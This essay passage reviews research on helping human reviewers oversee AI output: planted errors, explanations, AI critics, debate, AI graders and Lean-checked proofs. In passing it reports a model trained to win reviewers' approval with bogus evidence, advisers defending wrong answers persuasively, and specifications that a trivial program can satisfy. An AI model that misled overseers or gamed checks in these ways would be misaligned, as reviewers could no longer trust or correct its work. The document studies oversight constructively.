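The form of the AI's advice can also affect whether people adopt its bias. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental health crisis. Their decisions showed no bias without AI. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Their decisions stayed unbiased when the system only attached a descriptive flag to the case. Because flags leave the decision to the person,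 they may also do less to correct a person who is wrong.

### Planting errors on purpose

Real weapons are rare in airport baggage, so software inserts pictures of threats into the X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells the screener immediately afterwards whether she spotted the test. This gives her something to find and lets her employer measure her detection rate.

An organisation could do the same with AI output. Suppose the 20 reviewers in the earlier example read 2,000 outputs a day, and the organisation replaced 100 of these with outputs containing known errors. Errors would then make up about 7% of what the reviewers read instead of 2%. If they caught 70 of the 100, the organisation could estimate after a single day that they detect about 70% of such errors, give or take 9 percentage points. But the reviewers would read 100 fewer real outputs. If they had caught 70% of real errors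 before, they would now have to catch about 74% of those they saw to stop as many.

The best reason to expect such an increase comes from visual search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, in which short bursts of common targets helped people find more of the rare ones. The bursts seem to have made people more willing to report a target, not better at judging whether one was there, and planted errors probably affect reviewers in the same way. This added suspicion is useful only where missing an error does far more harm than rejecting correct work.

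Planted errors must also resemble real ones. A reviewer who learns to recognise the tests will score well on them and still miss real errors. Catching a crude mistake in a memo won't prepare her for a plausible one backed by a persuasive argument, and such arguments are hard to write on purpose. Someone also has to remove every planted error afterwards, since reviewers will approve some of them. Planting errors helps against inattention and approval fatigue, but not if reviewers have too much to read or can't see what is wrong with an argument.

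### When explanations help

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when an AI explains its reasoning. Participants judged the tone of reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. This raised both $a_R$ and $a_W$, so by Bayes' rule an acceptance was only slightly better evidence than before that the answer was right.

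A reader can take the mere presence of reasons as a sign of competence. *Who Does What?*, a catalogue of the roles researchers give to language models, cites a finding by Steyvers and colleagues that explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, explain when explanations help reviewers. In their account, a reviewer weighs effort against benefit. She can accept the AI's answer with no effort, solve the problem herself, or use the explanation to check the answer. She'll check only if the effort is small enough for what she stands to gain, so an explanation that is as hard to verify as the problem is to solve doesn't help her.

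"Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making" reports five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. A highlighted route saves a lot of work in a hard maze, because anyone can see whether it runs through a wall, but saves almost none in an easy one. As predicted, overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money a right answer earned. The paper suggests that some earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations didn't make checking much easier.

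Another pair of experiments fits this account. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, asked people to find the shortest path through a network or to correct spelling and grammar. They hoped that partial explanations would make people work out the rest. Partial explanations reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions compared with no explanations, but full explanations reduced it more. Withholding half of an explanation that people could otherwise check at a glance makes it harder to check.

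Medical reasoning is much harder to check at a glance. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, each from a short description and at least one scan. A control group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats.

| Format of GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Doctors' gain over no AI | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | Followed a right diagnosis with a right explanation |
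|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 31% | 90% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 points | 80% | 88% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% | 91% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the steps helped doctors identify the model's errors. Their figures support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the ranked list, which doctors followed in 80% of cases where its first choice and the reasons for it were wrong. A list of five possibilities may look complete and keep the reader from considering others.

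Doctors followed GPT-4's wrong advice equally often whether it gave step-by-step reasoning or only a diagnosis. Part of the 12-point gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers compared only cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Another analysis, which kept all the cases and adjusted for whether the advice was right, still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The steps also tripled the length of the output, from about 63 words to 189.

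Developers who want explanations to help reviewers should therefore choose ones that let reviewers check the answer quickly, such as a page reference, a highlighted route or an input that crashes a program. A fluent account of why the answer is right mainly gives reviewers more to read, and it may persuade them even when the answer is wrong.

### AI critics

A critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's output and describes them to the reviewer, who then checks those faults instead of searching for them herself. In the earlier example of a program whose author wrongly claims that it never crashes, a critic could name an input that crashes it, and the reviewer would only have to try that input.

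OpenAI published two early tests of AI-written criticism. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find bugs in code. They paid people to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one, so that CriticGPT could be trained on known bugs. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's comments to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time, but CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it wrote more complete reviews than people alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone.

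A critic helps a busy team less when it raises more of those false alarms. Suppose a critic checks the 10,000 daily outputs, 200 of which contain errors, and flags 80% of the errors and 10% of the sound outputs. That makes 1,140 flags, of which 160 are real problems. At four minutes each, the 20 reviewers can check every flag in 4,560 of their 8,000 minutes. If they recognise 70% of the real problems, they stop 112 errors, compared with 28 without the critic. If the critic flagged 30% of the sound outputs, there would be 3,100 flags, more than the team could check, and the reviewers would stop about 72 errors.

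A critic can also persuade reviewers, and later work suggests giving them evidence rather than conclusions. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check facts in AI output with an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and an explanation. They judged better when to trust it when it showed only the search results and the evidence it had found.

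The olympiad graders' AI-written notes followed the same principle. Dekoninck and colleagues instructed the model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to list possible gaps in a proof without saying whether the proof was correct. They found no more agreement between the graders' decisions and o4-mini's own verdicts after introducing the notes than before, so the notes don't seem to have pulled graders towards its verdicts.

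### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and criticize each other's arguments in front of the reviewer. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the reviewer questions a single adviser who argues for one answer, right or wrong. The quiz in which Claude argued for an assigned answer was effectively a consultancy.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues used people as both advisers and judges. The questions came from the same collection of long reading passages that Wen and colleagues used. Only the advisers could read the passage, but they could show the judge short quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter.

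In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the advisers with language models. Human judges reached 88% accuracy after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Judges also became more accurate as the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. When both debaters are more persuasive, the one defending the right answer seems to benefit more. A more persuasive adviser is more dangerous in a consultancy, because it defends a wrong answer half the time.

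In both experiments, the judge knew when a quotation came from the passage. That matters because Wen and colleagues' trained model won approval partly with bogus evidence. A debater has fewer ways to cheat when it can't invent quotations and its opponent can supply the missing context.

The comparison with consultancy favors debate in one respect, because the consultants were wrong half the time, while a deployed model may be wrong one time in ten. Suppose judges are right 95% of the time when the consultant is right and 53% when it is wrong, which averages 74%. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, judges would be right on 91% of questions, more than the 84% they got right after a debate. But they would still miss nearly half of the consultant's errors, which reviewers are there to catch.

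In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) used weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks than earlier studies, including mathematics and code. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It also clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results for that comparison were mixed on other tasks.

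A question about a story is close to the best case for debate, since a single quotation can settle it. None of these experiments set out to test obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. Debate also doesn't help a human judge review more content, because she has to read both sides. It would save time only if it were used to train models in advance or if AIs did the judging.

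### Who checks the AI grader

Replacing the human judge with a model removes the limit on volume. Anthropic's automated check, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its tester study, can review every command an agent proposes. However, it is difficult to know when such a model is wrong.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) measured this for advanced undergraduate and early graduate mathematics. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 problems. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading them, with two experts per problem where possible and a third to settle disagreements. Seven models then graded the same proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

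| AI grader | Passed, of all proofs | Passed, of proofs the experts failed | Failed, of proofs the experts passed | Share of its passes that the experts failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | about 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | about 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | about 27% |

The approximate figures follow from the others. Of all the proofs, 32% were bad, so a pass from GPT-5.2 Pro roughly halves the risk that a proof is bad, while a pass from Llama 4 Maverick provides little information. DeepSeek-V3 passed two in five of the bad proofs, and its overall pass rate was closest to the experts' only because it also failed some good ones, which partly offset that error.

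As graders, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave slightly higher marks to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, though GPT-5.2 Pro did not. A stricter marking scheme hardly changed how well GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts, so better instructions are unlikely to be enough.

Dekoninck and colleagues had earlier reported better results. GPT-5 judged competition proofs correctly 90.8% of the time, about as well as their human graders, and a small model they trained on those graders' decisions reached 88.1%. GPT-5.2 Pro's figures in QEDBench work out at about 82%. The two collections of proofs differ in subject and in what counts as a pass, so the gap doesn't mean that the newer model is worse, but a grader's accuracy on one kind of proof doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on another.

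Stronger models are now available and may well be stricter, but testing this would require new grades from experts. Estimating a leniency rate near 38% to within 10 points takes about 90 bad proofs, or about 280 proofs in total if a third are bad. Grading them would take experts over 200 hours at the pace of the QEDBench graders. That is a lot of work for one test, but little if the grader then handles a million proofs of the same kind. The organisation would have to repeat the test whenever the grader or the type of proof changed, and especially if it trained a model to earn the grader's approval.

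### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, reviewers can avoid judging the argument at all by having software check the proof. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a programming language called Lean. Lean breaks the proof into elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules. If one step in 100,000 doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof, regardless of how confident the wording or elegant the typesetting is.

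Formal proof checking addresses both persuasion and volume. Persuasive wording doesn't affect whether a proof assistant's kernel accepts a proof, and a longer proof takes more computer time rather than more of a reviewer's time. Formal checking also rules out obfuscated arguments, because the writer has to supply every step and the kernel checks each one.

Until recently, the drawback was that few proofs existed in this form. In a 2025 comparison by Dekoninck and colleagues on university competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing ordinary mathematical prose, solved four times as many as the best model that wrote formal proofs. The gap has since closed quickly. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the proof was in Lean a day later. OpenAI (2026) published both versions on October 26, as it describes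 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The theorem implies two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension, so a hidden mistake would have undermined those results too.

People still have to check that the formal statement says what they meant, and small differences matter. Leaving out how mathematicians measure the size of a wave, the local smoothing conjecture says that some constant $C$ limits how large a wave $u_f$ can become relative to its starting state $f$:

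$$\exists C \;\; \forall f: \quad \|u_f\| \le C\,\|f\|.$$

The same $C$ has to work for every starting state. Suppose someone formalising such a statement swapped the first two symbols:

$$\forall f \;\; \exists C: \quad \|u_f\| \le C\,\|f\|.$$

Now $C$ can be different for each wave. As long as both sizes are finite and $f$ isn't zero, choosing $C = \|u_f\|/\|f\|$ proves the theorem. Lean would correctly accept this proof, even though the theorem would be worthless.

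Definitions need the same care. Lean's standard library sets 1 divided by 0 equal to 0, which is convenient for programmers but can make a formula mean something unexpected. A theorem whose conditions contradict each other is also easy to prove, because it applies to nothing. A reviewer should also use Lean to list the assumptions behind the proof, in case the writer has added one as an axiom or left a gap with Lean's placeholder for unfinished work.

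All this takes a specialist, but she only has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. For a famous conjecture, many specialists know what the statement should be and will check it. If AI systems produce thousands of new theorems a week, each with its own definitions, there could be too many statements for specialists to read.

The same method works for software if someone writes down exactly what the program should do. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and a machine can prove that it does. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. A reviewer can read those two requirements far faster than the program, but only someone who knows what the program is for will notice if the second is missing.
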